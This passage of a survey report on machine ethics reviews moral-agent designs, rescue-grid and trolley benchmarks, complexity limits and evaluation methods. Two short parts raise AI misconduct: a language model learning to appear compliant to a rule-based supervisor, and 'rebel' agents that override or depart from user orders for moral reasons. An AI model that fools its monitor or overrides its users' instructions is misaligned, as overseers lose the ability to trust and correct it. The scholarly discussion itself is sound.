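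Omissions are harder to notice. The Reddit program cannot record consent, past events or an imbalance of power, as its designers acknowledge. If a comment mentions that the writer is the other person's boss, the program leaves that fact out even if the model interprets the sentence correctly.

### Judging an agent by what it does

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that older standards for moral machines no longer fit because they assumed that people could follow a program's reasoning, which they cannot do for a model with billions of parameters. It proposes asking whether the system reliably acts as a moral person would, responds to the relevant facts, accepts correction and gives reasons people can assess.

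He develops this into ten criteria. The system should agree with widely accepted norms, adjust to context, stay faithful to a set of values and respect that people hold different moral views. It should also hold up when people try to make it fail, change in response to feedback, give at least partial insight into its reasoning and work independently within ethical limits. The other two criteria are trustworthiness, which combines several of the rest, and moral imagination, the ability to go beyond the moral ideas in its training data. Brophy illustrates the criteria with a self-driving public bus, and supplementary material describes how ChatGPT-4o handled the bus's dilemmas.

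He doubts that hybrids are a solution. A language model supervised by a rule-based program might learn to look compliant, and a rigid supervisor could miss what a much more capable model is doing. This objection applies mainly to designs in which the model acts and the rules restrain it. A model that only extracts facts has fewer opportunities to get around the rules, though it could still distort the facts.

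Extraction errors are a good argument for Brophy's approach, because testing the whole system's behaviour covers the reading stage, which a proof about the reasoner leaves out. For example, a hospital can learn more about how often a system wrongly withholds penicillin by testing it on a thousand real notes than from a proof.

However, a model's behaviour in a test is only a limited guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost every study gave the model a description with the morally relevant facts already picked out. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. Only one study, on text-based games, made the model find those facts in a stream of raw information. Many of the test cases are also publicly available, so newer models may have seen them in training.

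A model's answers about what should happen are not evidence of what it would do, either. According to the survey, language models' understanding of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour, so ChatGPT-4o's answers about the bus are weak evidence of how it would act when driving.

Brophy's treatment of reasons is the most doubtful part of his proposal. He accepts sound explanations that a model constructs after the decision, and calls this "sound confabulation". But people ask for reasons partly to predict what someone will do next. If a bus outputs the explanation that it braked for a child, passengers will expect it to brake for the next child, and a made-up reason gives them no basis for that. None of the 69 studies tested whether a model's stated reasons were the ones behind its verdicts.

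Brophy admits that several of his criteria are hard to measure and calls them "aspirational and developmental". With a hybrid, engineers can combine his approach with inspection. They can test the whole system on raw notes, and when it withholds penicillin from the wrong patient, check the extracted facts to see whether the error came from the reader or the rules.

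## Moral rebel agents: rules and outcomes compared on one task

Arkin's governor, Winfield's robots and the agent on the bridge had different tasks, so their results don't show whether a machine does better with rules or with forecasts. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, gave five agent designs the same task. Each agent has orders to rescue one person, and on the way it may come across others who need help.

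*Moral rebellion* means departing from a user's task for a moral reason. The first "rebel agents" were characters in interactive digital environments who could override a user's commands that conflicted with their motivations or with the story. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, applies a similar idea to assistive machines such as guide robots, which sometimes have to refuse a command to keep their user safe. Mirsky argues that a robot's disobedience should suit its level of autonomy, so that the robot stays committed to its longer-term mission and to what its user expects.

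### A grid with five victims

The simulation uses a 20-by-20 grid with one rescue vehicle, five victims and a safe haven in the lower right corner. Five hazard zones, each four squares by four, represent dangers such as fire or flooding. The user assigns the agent one victim, called John in the paper's example. The vehicle must reach each victim within 45 time units to save them, and it can carry two people at once.

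The only norm is to stay out of the hazard zones. The vehicle can enter them, but each move into a hazard square counts as a violation. Every move takes one time unit, except that in one of the experiment's two versions, a move into a hazard square takes six.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five agents on 1,000 random scenarios in each version, for a total of 10,000 runs. They measured whether the agent rescued the assigned victim, how many victims it rescued in total, how many violations it committed and how long each mission took.

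### Five ways to change a plan

The agents all start with the same plan: go to John, pick him up, drive to the safe haven and drop him off. A hierarchical task network, a type of planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, produces it. The designs differ in what they do before the next move:

- **Amoral:** make the planned move.
- **Deontic:** if the planned move leads into a hazard square and another possible move does not, make the other move.
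- **Utilitarian:** if the vehicle has room and another victim is within five squares, predict the situation just after picking that victim up. If its utility is higher than the present one, fetch the victim first and then return to the original task.
- **Utilitarian-deontic (UD):** do the same, but only if the extra rescue respects the norm.
- **Dutiful:** do the same as UD, but only if the vehicle could still reach John in time afterwards, and only once per mission.

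The utility of a situation is

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Arkin's governor and GRACE's guard can only block an action, whereas three of these designs can add a rescue that nobody ordered. The same researchers had earlier built a simpler rebel agent, which was given fixed directives along with its user's tasks. *R-HTN* (Munoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares a version that stops when it detects that it is violating a directive with one that looks for a different plan.

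The printed rules don't fully match the descriptions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues write that the Utilitarian agent may break the norm to rescue someone, but its rule excludes any victim inside a hazard zone, so its violations must come from the squares it drives through to reach other victims. The printed UD rule checks only the victim's location. Since the UD agent never entered a hazard square, the program must also have steered it around those squares.

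### What happened to John

| Agent | Rescued John (hazards slow the vehicle) | Rescued John (hazards cost no extra time) | Total rescues (hazards slow the vehicle) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | fewest | some |
| Utilitarian | lowest rate | 63.3% | more than Amoral, fewer than UD | most |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | at most one per mission | none |
| UD | second-lowest rate | 50.7% | second most | none |
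| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | most | none |

The Deontic agent rescued John more often than the Amoral agent, even though rescuing him is the Amoral agent's only goal, because crossing hazards causes delays. Driving straight across a hazard zone takes 25 time units, since four of the five moves are slow, while driving around it in open ground takes at most 9. The rule against hazards therefore also helps the Deontic agent choose faster routes.

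When crossing a hazard takes no extra time, the Amoral agent always succeeds, since no two squares are more than 38 moves apart. The Deontic and Dutiful agents still fail in 189 of the 1,000 scenarios. Hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 squares, or 20%, so most of the people these agents failed to save were probably inside a hazard zone.

In this version, the hazards do not damage the vehicle, hurt its passengers or slow it down, so the norm protects nobody. The agents still obey it perfectly and let people die as a result. Many people would want a rescue robot to break such a rule. The designers could make it a soft constraint that the agents may break when they cannot reach a victim otherwise.

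Combining rules with outcomes also made the UD agent rescue John less often than the Utilitarian agent when hazards caused no delay. This was probably because the UD agent made similar detours for other victims but also had to drive around the hazards. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, likewise found that an agent behaves differently on the same task depending on whether its designers frame a norm in deontological or utilitarian terms.

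### Why UD abandons John and Dutiful does not

Suppose John is 20 moves away and has 22 time units left. Another victim, Sheila, is 4 moves away in a different direction and 22 moves from John.

1. Both agents predict the situation after picking up Sheila. Carrying her adds 50 and the trip costs 4, so utility rises by 46.
2. The rescue doesn't involve any hazards, so the norm allows it.
3. The UD agent fetches Sheila. It would now reach John after 4 + 22 = 26 time units, which is too late.
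4. The Dutiful agent makes the same calculation before it sets off, finds that 26 is more than 22, and goes to John.

The UD agent's forecast ends when it picks up Sheila. John dies 18 time units later, so the forecast leaves out the 100-point penalty for his death. Once the Dutiful agent has picked up John, it has kept its commitment and can stop for someone else on the way to the safe haven.

The limit of one extra rescue may also explain part of the difference. If the UD agent stops for two other people, the vehicle is full and has no room for John, while the Dutiful agent always keeps a place for him. The experiment introduced the limit and the check on John's deadline together, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from each.

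Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the results show the limitations of purely utilitarian reasoning. However, when hazards took no extra time, the Dutiful agent rescued 1.540 people per mission and the UD agent only 1.361, so the UD agent did worse even by the utilitarian standard. It did worse because its forecast was too short. An agent that compared whole missions under the same ban on hazards and chose the one with the most rescues would save at least as many people as the Dutiful agent.

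Such an agent would still abandon John if he were alone on the far side of the grid and two other victims were close together. It would save those two, while the Dutiful agent would save only John. This is the real conflict between outcomes and commitment, and the averages don't show how often it came up or how many lives were lost because the Dutiful agent put John first.

### MoralityGym's ranked norms

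The rescue agents follow rules their designers wrote. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests reinforcement learning agents on 98 problems modelled on the trolley problem. The problems are variations on 11 layouts, with different numbers of humans, animals and robots in danger.

The agent moves around a grid and has to reach a goal square. It can also flip a lever or push someone who is next to it. Trolleys keep moving, so the agent can divert one only if it reaches the lever in time. Some layouts have several trolleys and levers, and in others the agent must choose between its own safety and other people's.

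Each norm has four parts:

- a label for the behaviour or outcome it covers, such as harming someone by pushing them;
- a function that measures how far the agent's conduct fits that label, from 0 to 1;
- a force, which determines its rank;
- a status, either prescribed or prohibited.

The score for a prescribed norm is the measured value, and the score for a prohibited norm is 1 minus that value. A *morality chain* lists the norms in order of force. The agent's overall score is a weighted average in which the lowest norm has a weight of 1, and every higher norm has a weight of

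(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designers consider significant. If β is 0.01 and there are two norms, their weights are 200 and 1.

In one layout, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can flip a switch, which kills three people on a side track, or push one bystander in front of the trolley. The formula gives these scores for the two possible chains:

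| Option | Deaths | Score if "no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise harm" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The order of the norms determines which option is best, as it does with Welsh's tiers. Unlike strict tiers, the weights let an agent accept a very small risk of violating the top norm. A chance below one in 200 of causing personal harm lowers an option's score by less than 1 point before averaging, so a large enough reduction in deaths can outweigh it.

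However, the overall score shows little about how well an agent follows the lower norms. In the first chain, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, only 0.002 less than one that flips the switch. Rosen and colleagues therefore also report a separate score for each norm.

### How the learning agents did

An agent's ordinary reward is 100 points for reaching the goal and −100 for being hit, minus a small penalty for each step. The people on the tracks do not affect it. Rosen and colleagues trained four learners and compared them with an agent that moves at random:

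- *PPO*, a standard learning algorithm, received only the ordinary reward.
- *Shaped PPO* received the ordinary reward minus a penalty for violating the norms.
- *PPO-Lagrangian* adjusted the weight of the penalty during training to keep violations under a limit.
- *CPO* (constrained policy optimisation) also learned under a limit on violations, but by restricting how its behaviour could change at each update.

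These are average scores for four of the fourteen combinations of chain and layout:

| Layout and chain | Shaped PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard switch, fewest harmed | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.265 |
| "Switch7", a more complex switch layout, fewest harmed | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| push or switch, no personal harm first | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.475 |
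| the same with self-sacrifice | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.956 |

Shaped PPO had the best score in all fourteen. PPO was good at protecting itself but did worse than random in twelve, which is not surprising, since nothing in its reward discouraged it from harming others. PPO-Lagrangian was more disappointing, because it did worse than random in thirteen even though its training included the moral penalty.

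The random agent scored 0.956 in the last row without learning anything about morality, so a high score on this measure does not show that an agent has learned to act morally. The highest-ranked norms in that layout forbid pushing others into harm, which an agent moving at random probably seldom does. The random agent beat CPO in this layout and in one other.

### The designers' choices

Shaped PPO's penalty and final score come from the same chain of norms, so its success shows that it learned to satisfy those norms, not that the norms are right. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes a related objection to work by David Abel and colleagues. Their agent learned sensible behaviour in two toy dilemmas, but the paper argues that this behaviour was moral only incidentally, because the agent was maximising a reward that its designers had defined as ethical.

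The absence of violations in the rescue experiment has a similar explanation. The Deontic agent avoids hazard squares, and the researchers count moves into hazard squares, so a score of zero confirms that the code works as its designers intended. The comparisons between designs are more informative, because the agents shared a planner and differed only in how they could change the plan. Nobody had to write a rule saying that avoiding hazards helps John in one version and leads to his death in the other.

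The comparisons depend on the settings. With a deadline of 200 time units instead of 45, the UD agent could usually fetch Sheila and still reach John, and its disadvantage might almost disappear. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues accept that their rules are specific to the rescue grid and that other tasks would need new ones.

The norms in MoralityGym are simplified too. "No personal harm" forbids pushing a man into the trolley's path but not pulling a lever that drops him there through a trapdoor, although his body stops the trolley in both cases. The doctrine of double effect treats the two acts alike. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their norms omit some distinctions about causes and responsibility, and that a strict ranking cannot represent a dilemma between two equally strong duties.

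*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) questions the use of philosophers' dilemmas as benchmarks. Thomson used her dilemmas to find out which features of a case matter morally, but a benchmark's designers must decide that before they can score an answer. The agents in both simulations also receive the relevant facts ready-made, such as where everyone is and which squares are dangerous.

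The rescue agents have no information about why the user chose John, which would matter a great deal in practice. Another vehicle may be on its way to Sheila, in which case John would die needlessly if the agent made a detour to her. Or the user may not have noticed her and would be glad of the detour. The Dutiful agent treats both situations the same way because it checks only whether it can still reach John in time.

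## What the systems share and where each fails

The rescue grid test compared five designs from a single team. Nobody has yet put the deontic prover, Welsh's graphs, Winfield's robots and the other systems through a common test, so the comparison that follows is this report's own analysis of their published designs.

### A fall behind the bedroom door

Ruth is 82 and lives alone with a home-care robot, which she has told to keep out of her bedroom. One evening the robot hears a thud and a cry from behind the bedroom door. Suppose she has fallen and cannot get up, and nobody is answering the phone, so the robot can help her only by going in.

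| System | What people would have to supply | What it would compute |
|---|---|---|
| standard deontic logic in a prover | formulas for "keep out", "if she has fallen, help her" and "helping her requires going in" | a contradiction, because going in is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Welsh's graphs | causal links from falls to injuries, and scores on the six tiers | stay out, if going in costs autonomy (tier 2) and staying out costs physical needs (tier 3) |
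| ApplE | a graph of the entry, with its intention, consequences and principles | "wrong" if someone rated the loss of privacy as moderate, but not if they rated it as mild |
| naval mission orders | a next task for every outcome | the task on the list, such as "halt and await further orders" |
| Winfield's robots | positions, movements and danger scores | a tie on her safety, because the forecast covers movement towards danger and she has already fallen; with the explicit rules, her order then decides |
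| causal models with double effect | equations, utilities and the robot's intention | going in is permissible, because the loss of privacy is a side effect |
| GRACE | default rules and their order | stay out, unless an advisor has taught it that helping after a fall comes first |
| Delphi | a sentence describing the case | a short judgment, which may vary with the wording |
| rebel agents | the bedroom as a hazard zone, and a value for each rescue | leave her, because no design makes an extra rescue inside a hazard zone |

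Several of these systems would leave Ruth on the floor without making a mistake in reasoning. If Welsh swapped two tiers, or Winfield's group scored the danger of lying injured for hours, the robot would go in. The verdict depends largely on what people enter in the middle column.

ApplE's verdict depends on whether the loss of privacy is labelled mild or moderate. With the illustrative scores used earlier, the good intention, the upheld principle and the violated principle add up to 1. A mild, short-term loss scores −1, for a total of 0, so the rule does not apply. A moderate loss scores −2, which brings the total to −1 and makes entering morally wrong. Ruth's injury doesn't affect the total, because it is a consequence of staying out.

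The prover's contradiction is easier to repair. The designers can use the conditional duties that solved Chisholm's paradox to say that the robot ought to keep out in general but ought to go in if someone falls. Double effect has a different problem, because it permits the robot to help Ruth but doesn't require it to.

A sensible person would probably call through the door first, since the thud could have been a dropped book and asking takes almost no effort. Most of these systems cannot work out the value of asking, because they treat the facts they receive as settled. A *partially observable Markov decision process* can be used to calculate that value, though it requires a lot of computation. The agent assigns a probability to each situation it might be in, and an action can be worth taking for what it reveals.

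### How quickly the options multiply

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, classifies moral problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. He mostly counts steps rather than seconds, so a problem stays in its class when computers get faster. These are the main classes, from easier to harder:

- **P:** the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n or n².
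- **NP:** a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but may not be able to find one that quickly.
- **PSPACE:** the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power, but the time may grow exponentially.
- **Undecidable:** no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in it. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method solves NP-complete problems in general, though nobody has proved it. The table also includes co-NP, where a computer can quickly check a counterexample, and #P, where the task is to count solutions.

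| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which single action is best, if the outcomes are known? | in P: one check per action |
| Does a plan respect rules about acts or goals? | in P: time grows in proportion to the input |
| Does a plan respect a principle of avoiding harm? | co-NP-complete |
| Is a plan permissible for a utilitarian? | PSPACE-complete |
| Exactly how probable is an outcome in a network of causes? | #P-complete |
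| What should an agent do if it can observe only part of the situation? | PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps, undecidable for an unlimited number |
| Is a formula true in every possible-worlds model? | PSPACE-complete in several basic modal logics |

The three results about plans come from a 2020 analysis by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, which Stenseke summarises. They support the common view that following rules takes less computation than comparing outcomes. But richer logics can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question posed in them. Stenseke lists a version of Horty's logic of agency as undecidable, so it must differ from the versions that Lyon and van Berkel's procedure can always settle.

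The trouble with outcomes starts when actions combine. If a robot with ten possible actions can take only one, it has ten outcomes to compare. If it can take up to two, and their order matters, it has 100. If it can take any number of them, once each, the count grows much faster. The last column below assumes that the robot can simulate 60 plans a second, which is the rate Winfield's engine reached with ten-second forecasts:

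| Possible actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, if order matters | Time to simulate every ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | about a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | about two days |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.5 billion years |

The order of actions often matters. Lifting Ruth before checking her neck for an injury is worse than checking first. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer 10,000 times as fast could not quite handle 23 actions instead of twenty in the same time.

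Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is correct if "perfect" means finding the best action in every possible case within a reasonable time, but people cannot do that either. The results also describe the worst case. They pose no problem for a robot that considers four actions for Ruth, and Stenseke accepts that small problems are manageable and that many real systems face quite different difficulties. The results matter most for ambitious designs, such as a robot that plans a whole day of care for a dozen residents.

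### Settling for nearly the best

A robot may need only a good plan, not the best one. Fast approximate methods exist for many hard problems, and some guarantee a limit on how far the answer can be from the best.

Stenseke points out that someone then has to decide how close an approximation must come to the best option. If the best option has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches 50, the designers need a reason for accepting 50. A delivery company might accept a route twice as long as necessary, but a rescue service would find it much harder to accept a plan that saves five people when another would have saved ten.

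Some problems are also hard to approximate. One of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard. In the general version, deciding whether the best reward is above zero is also PSPACE-hard, which rules out a useful guarantee for approximations. A robot that looks after several people who might fall has a similar problem.

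Simplifying the model can make the calculation easier. For example, a fast method can approximate probabilities in a causal network if the designers exclude probabilities close to zero. But a one-in-a-thousand chance that Ruth is bleeding internally may be the best reason to go in. Stenseke warns that a model simple enough to compute may fail to capture the real causes.

The remaining option is to use rules. A robot can look up "if someone falls, go to them" in a single step, but someone still has to do the work of finding a rule that gives good results. People often trust an old rule because it has served them well, without comparing it with the alternatives, an attitude Stenseke calls "optimistic conservatism".

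### What people have to write down

A rule of the form "if X, do Y" works only if the robot can recognise X and if Y is the right response every time X occurs. "If she has told you to keep out, keep out" fails the second condition when Ruth falls. The designers can add an exception for falls, but then she might call out that she is fine, and her speech might be slurred. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that if a machine must follow its rules strictly, the rule has to include every exception and can become extremely long. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances produce more than a million combinations.

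Designers whose systems judge actions by their outcomes have to write down values instead. Hospitals already measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of life for less if the patient is in poor health. This measure might capture what Ruth loses from a broken hip, but not what she loses when a machine comes into her bedroom. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the choice of measure can change the verdict.

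The Golden Rule ("treat others as you would like others to treat you") shows that gathering the necessary information can be much harder than doing the computation. If the robot considers only its own preferences, the calculation is quick but the result can be absurd. For example, a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. Stenseke calculates that considering everyone else's preferences would take 80 billion steps for two actions, eight billion people and five preferences per person. A fast computer could do that in minutes, but finding out how the two actions affect all those preferences would be far harder.

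Someone has to choose which facts are relevant enough to record, and the choice depends heavily on the system's job. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but it is hard to list all the ways a classroom robot could harm a child. The same fact can also support opposite conclusions in different situations. Silence from Ruth's bedroom at midnight suggests that she is asleep, but silence after a thud is alarming. Philosophers called *particularists* think that all moral features depend on context in this way, so general rules are only rough guides. A machine built on their view would have to judge the relevance of every feature anew in each case.

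Learning from examples may seem to avoid the choice, but it only moves it to an earlier stage. A formula from learning theory, which Stenseke cites, gives a number of examples that is enough to learn a rule:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

Here ε is the error rate the designers will accept, δ is the risk of missing that target they will accept, and |H| is the number of candidate rules. Suppose the robot describes each situation with 20 yes-or-no features, and ε and δ are both 5%. If every candidate rule is a list of features that must be present or absent, there are 3²⁰ candidates, and about 500 examples are enough. If the right rule could be any pattern of features, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 candidates, and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples.

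A robot like GRACE could therefore learn from a few hundred corrections only if somebody had already chosen features that could express the right rules and assumed that those rules were simple. Stenseke quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that the architects of a learning machine must decide in advance what makes up its world and which things in it count as similar.

### Whose answer should the robot give?

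Even with a complete record of the facts, people could still disagree. Ruth may value her privacy more than her safety, while her daughter would put safety first. The company that made the robot may care most about avoiding lawsuits.

Specialists cannot always agree on which moral theory a machine uses. For their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify each machine by type of moral theory. After several rounds of discussion, the three could not agree on four of the 49 papers. The survey team also sent the classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, six accepted the classifications unchanged and 12 proposed changes or further citations, most of them minor. Users can hardly be expected to identify the theory a program follows when experts sometimes cannot.

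Some designers leave the choice of theory or rules to whoever installs the system. This works quite well in the bedroom case, because Ruth is the person most affected. The robot could ask her on its first day whether it may come in if it hears her fall, and her answer would settle the question better than any of the nine systems could. This approach works less well if she shares the room with her husband, or if she develops dementia and nobody knows whether her old answer still applies.

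The law offers programmers only limited common ground. Stenseke notes that legislators often make laws vague on purpose, so that courts can work out what they mean as new situations arise. A robot can't consult a court, so its designers have to make the rule precise beforehand, and in doing so they settle questions that the legislators left open.

### From what people think to what is right

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a designer who wants to settle disagreements cannot justify a principle with data about what most people think the robot should do. The fact that most people judge that the robot should stay out doesn't imply that it should. The inference is valid only with a further premise, such as "machines ought to share our values", which is itself a moral claim that more data about people's values cannot establish.

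Collecting data only from unbiased people does not help either. Irrelevant factors can sway even professional ethicists' intuitions, as Hooker and Kim suspected when they criticised GenEth. The designers would already need a principle to pick out the unbiased judgments.

Kim and colleagues propose to divide the work. An ethical principle generates a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if an action is to be ethical, and data determine whether it is true. The procedure is as follows:

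1. State the *action plan*, which consists of the action and the agent's reasons for it.
2. Apply a principle to the plan to produce a test proposition.
3. Use observation or machine learning to find out whether the proposition is true.
4. Reject the plan if it is false.

Their first principle, generalisation, is the consistency test that Hooker and Kim applied to the ambulance driver's siren. For someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it, the test proposition is that he could still get away with it if everyone with the same reasons stole too. A survey of shopkeepers could show that they would then install better security, making the proposition false. The survey is used only to find out what shopkeepers would do, so their opinion of theft doesn't matter.

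Opinions can matter in the same indirect way when the principle is to maximise utility. In some countries, drivers on a main road expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap and make allowances for it. Elsewhere, pulling out this way causes accidents. A self-driving car therefore needs data about local attitudes to predict what will happen, but the principle still determines what counts as a good result.

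Their third principle, respect for autonomy, fits Ruth's case well. It forbids an action plan that must conflict with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans do not conflict if their reasons can never apply at the same time. Suppose Ruth's plan is "if I want privacy and do not need help, I will keep the robot out", and the robot's is "if she needs help, I will go in". Since she cannot both need help and not need it, going in respects her autonomy. But if she meant "keep out even if I fall", the plans conflict and the robot must stay in the hall. Data from other users could show which meaning is more common, but it would be better to ask Ruth.

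One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows a weakness in the method. A pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another car close behind it. The driver can brake hard and risk a crash with the car behind, or carry on and hit the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because it is *possible*, even if improbable, that the driver behind will avoid injury. The test would give the same answer whether the risk to the driver behind was 1% or 99%. They also say there is no need to check the other principles, so the size of the risk never affects the decision.

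They also do not defend their principles in the paper but refer readers to other work, so someone who prefers Welsh's tiers would need a separate argument to change their mind. People's judgments cannot prove a principle, but they can give a reason to doubt it. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian rule forbade Bob to give Alice flowers in order to please Celia. If nearly everyone still finds the gift harmless after thinking it over, the designers should reconsider the rule.

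### Checking the program and checking the code

Researchers in machine ethics have not agreed on how to evaluate a moral machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare the problem with judging a thermostat, which either switches the heating on at the right temperature or does not. An image classifier is likewise right or wrong about whether a picture shows a giraffe. But philosophers disagree about whether objective moral facts exist, and even those who believe in them admit that such facts are harder to identify than an animal in a picture.

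The survey sorts evaluations into tests, proofs, informal checks and none at all. Tests compare a machine with experts, non-experts or the law. Informal checks use example scenarios or a judgment that the results look reasonable. The same scheme fits the newer systems:

| Evaluation | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| logical proof | hospital code O\* | the code guarantees the stated outcome |
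| model checking | Bremner and colleagues' decision module | the module follows its three laws, given its beliefs |
| test against non-experts | Delphi | the program predicts crowdworkers' judgments |
| example scenarios | ApplE's three stories | the rules can reproduce a verdict that people already accept |
| none so far | GRACE | |

Nothing in the last column supports the claim that a code is morally right. A model checker could prove that Ruth's robot never enters the bedroom without permission, but the proof would still be correct if that rule kept the robot from helping her while she lay on the floor. Language models are usually tested for agreement with other people's judgments, which is closer to the question of moral rightness but shows only what people think.

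Results are also hard to compare. Stenseke wrote in 2023 that the field had no general or domain-specific benchmarks, so each evaluation applied only to its own experimental conditions. MoralityGym has since provided a shared set of problems for reinforcement learning agents, but they all resemble the trolley problem.

Researchers could get better evidence without first settling what morality is. They could give the same unlabelled cases to several systems and have people who had no part in the designs judge the answers and the reasons. For a home-care robot, they could also record how long people wait for help after a fall and how often the robot comes in when nobody wants it to. Ruth could use these figures to see what she was choosing between, though they would not determine how much privacy is worth.

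### The case against building them

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the burden of proof lies with machine ethicists to justify building moral machines, and that commercial development should go no further until someone meets it. Machine ethicists usually say that such machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, refuse immoral uses, reason better than people and teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons convincing. They argue, for example, that preventing harm requires making machines safe, which is different from giving them moral reasoning.

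The argument about safety is strong in Ruth's case. A pendant that detects falls and alerts a nurse would protect her without any moral reasoning, and the nurse could decide whether to go into the bedroom.

Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. They would rather ask which kinds of machine suit which settings than accept or reject all of them. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer a narrower proposal, like the Andersons', that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about what is right. Like Hooker and Kim, they reply that not acting is also a moral choice. They add that a ban would give up benefits, such as self-driving cars' potential to prevent accidents, and would remove a reason for people to try to resolve their disagreements.

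The point about not acting is a good reply to a designer who would leave the robot waiting in the hall, but a weaker one to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who could say that Ruth should have a pendant instead of a robot. The benefits of self-driving cars do not show that machines need explicit ethics either, since a car without it may prevent most accidents by braking promptly and staying in its lane.

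But the pendant's designers still face part of the moral question. They have to decide whether Ruth can cancel an alert, and whether the nurse should come anyway if she cancels it and then stops moving. In Moor's terms, the pendant is an implicit ethical agent. Dennis and Slavkovik prefer such agents where they are sufficient, and this one probably is. Their argument for explicit agents is more persuasive for a robot that also cooks, gives out medicine and answers the door.
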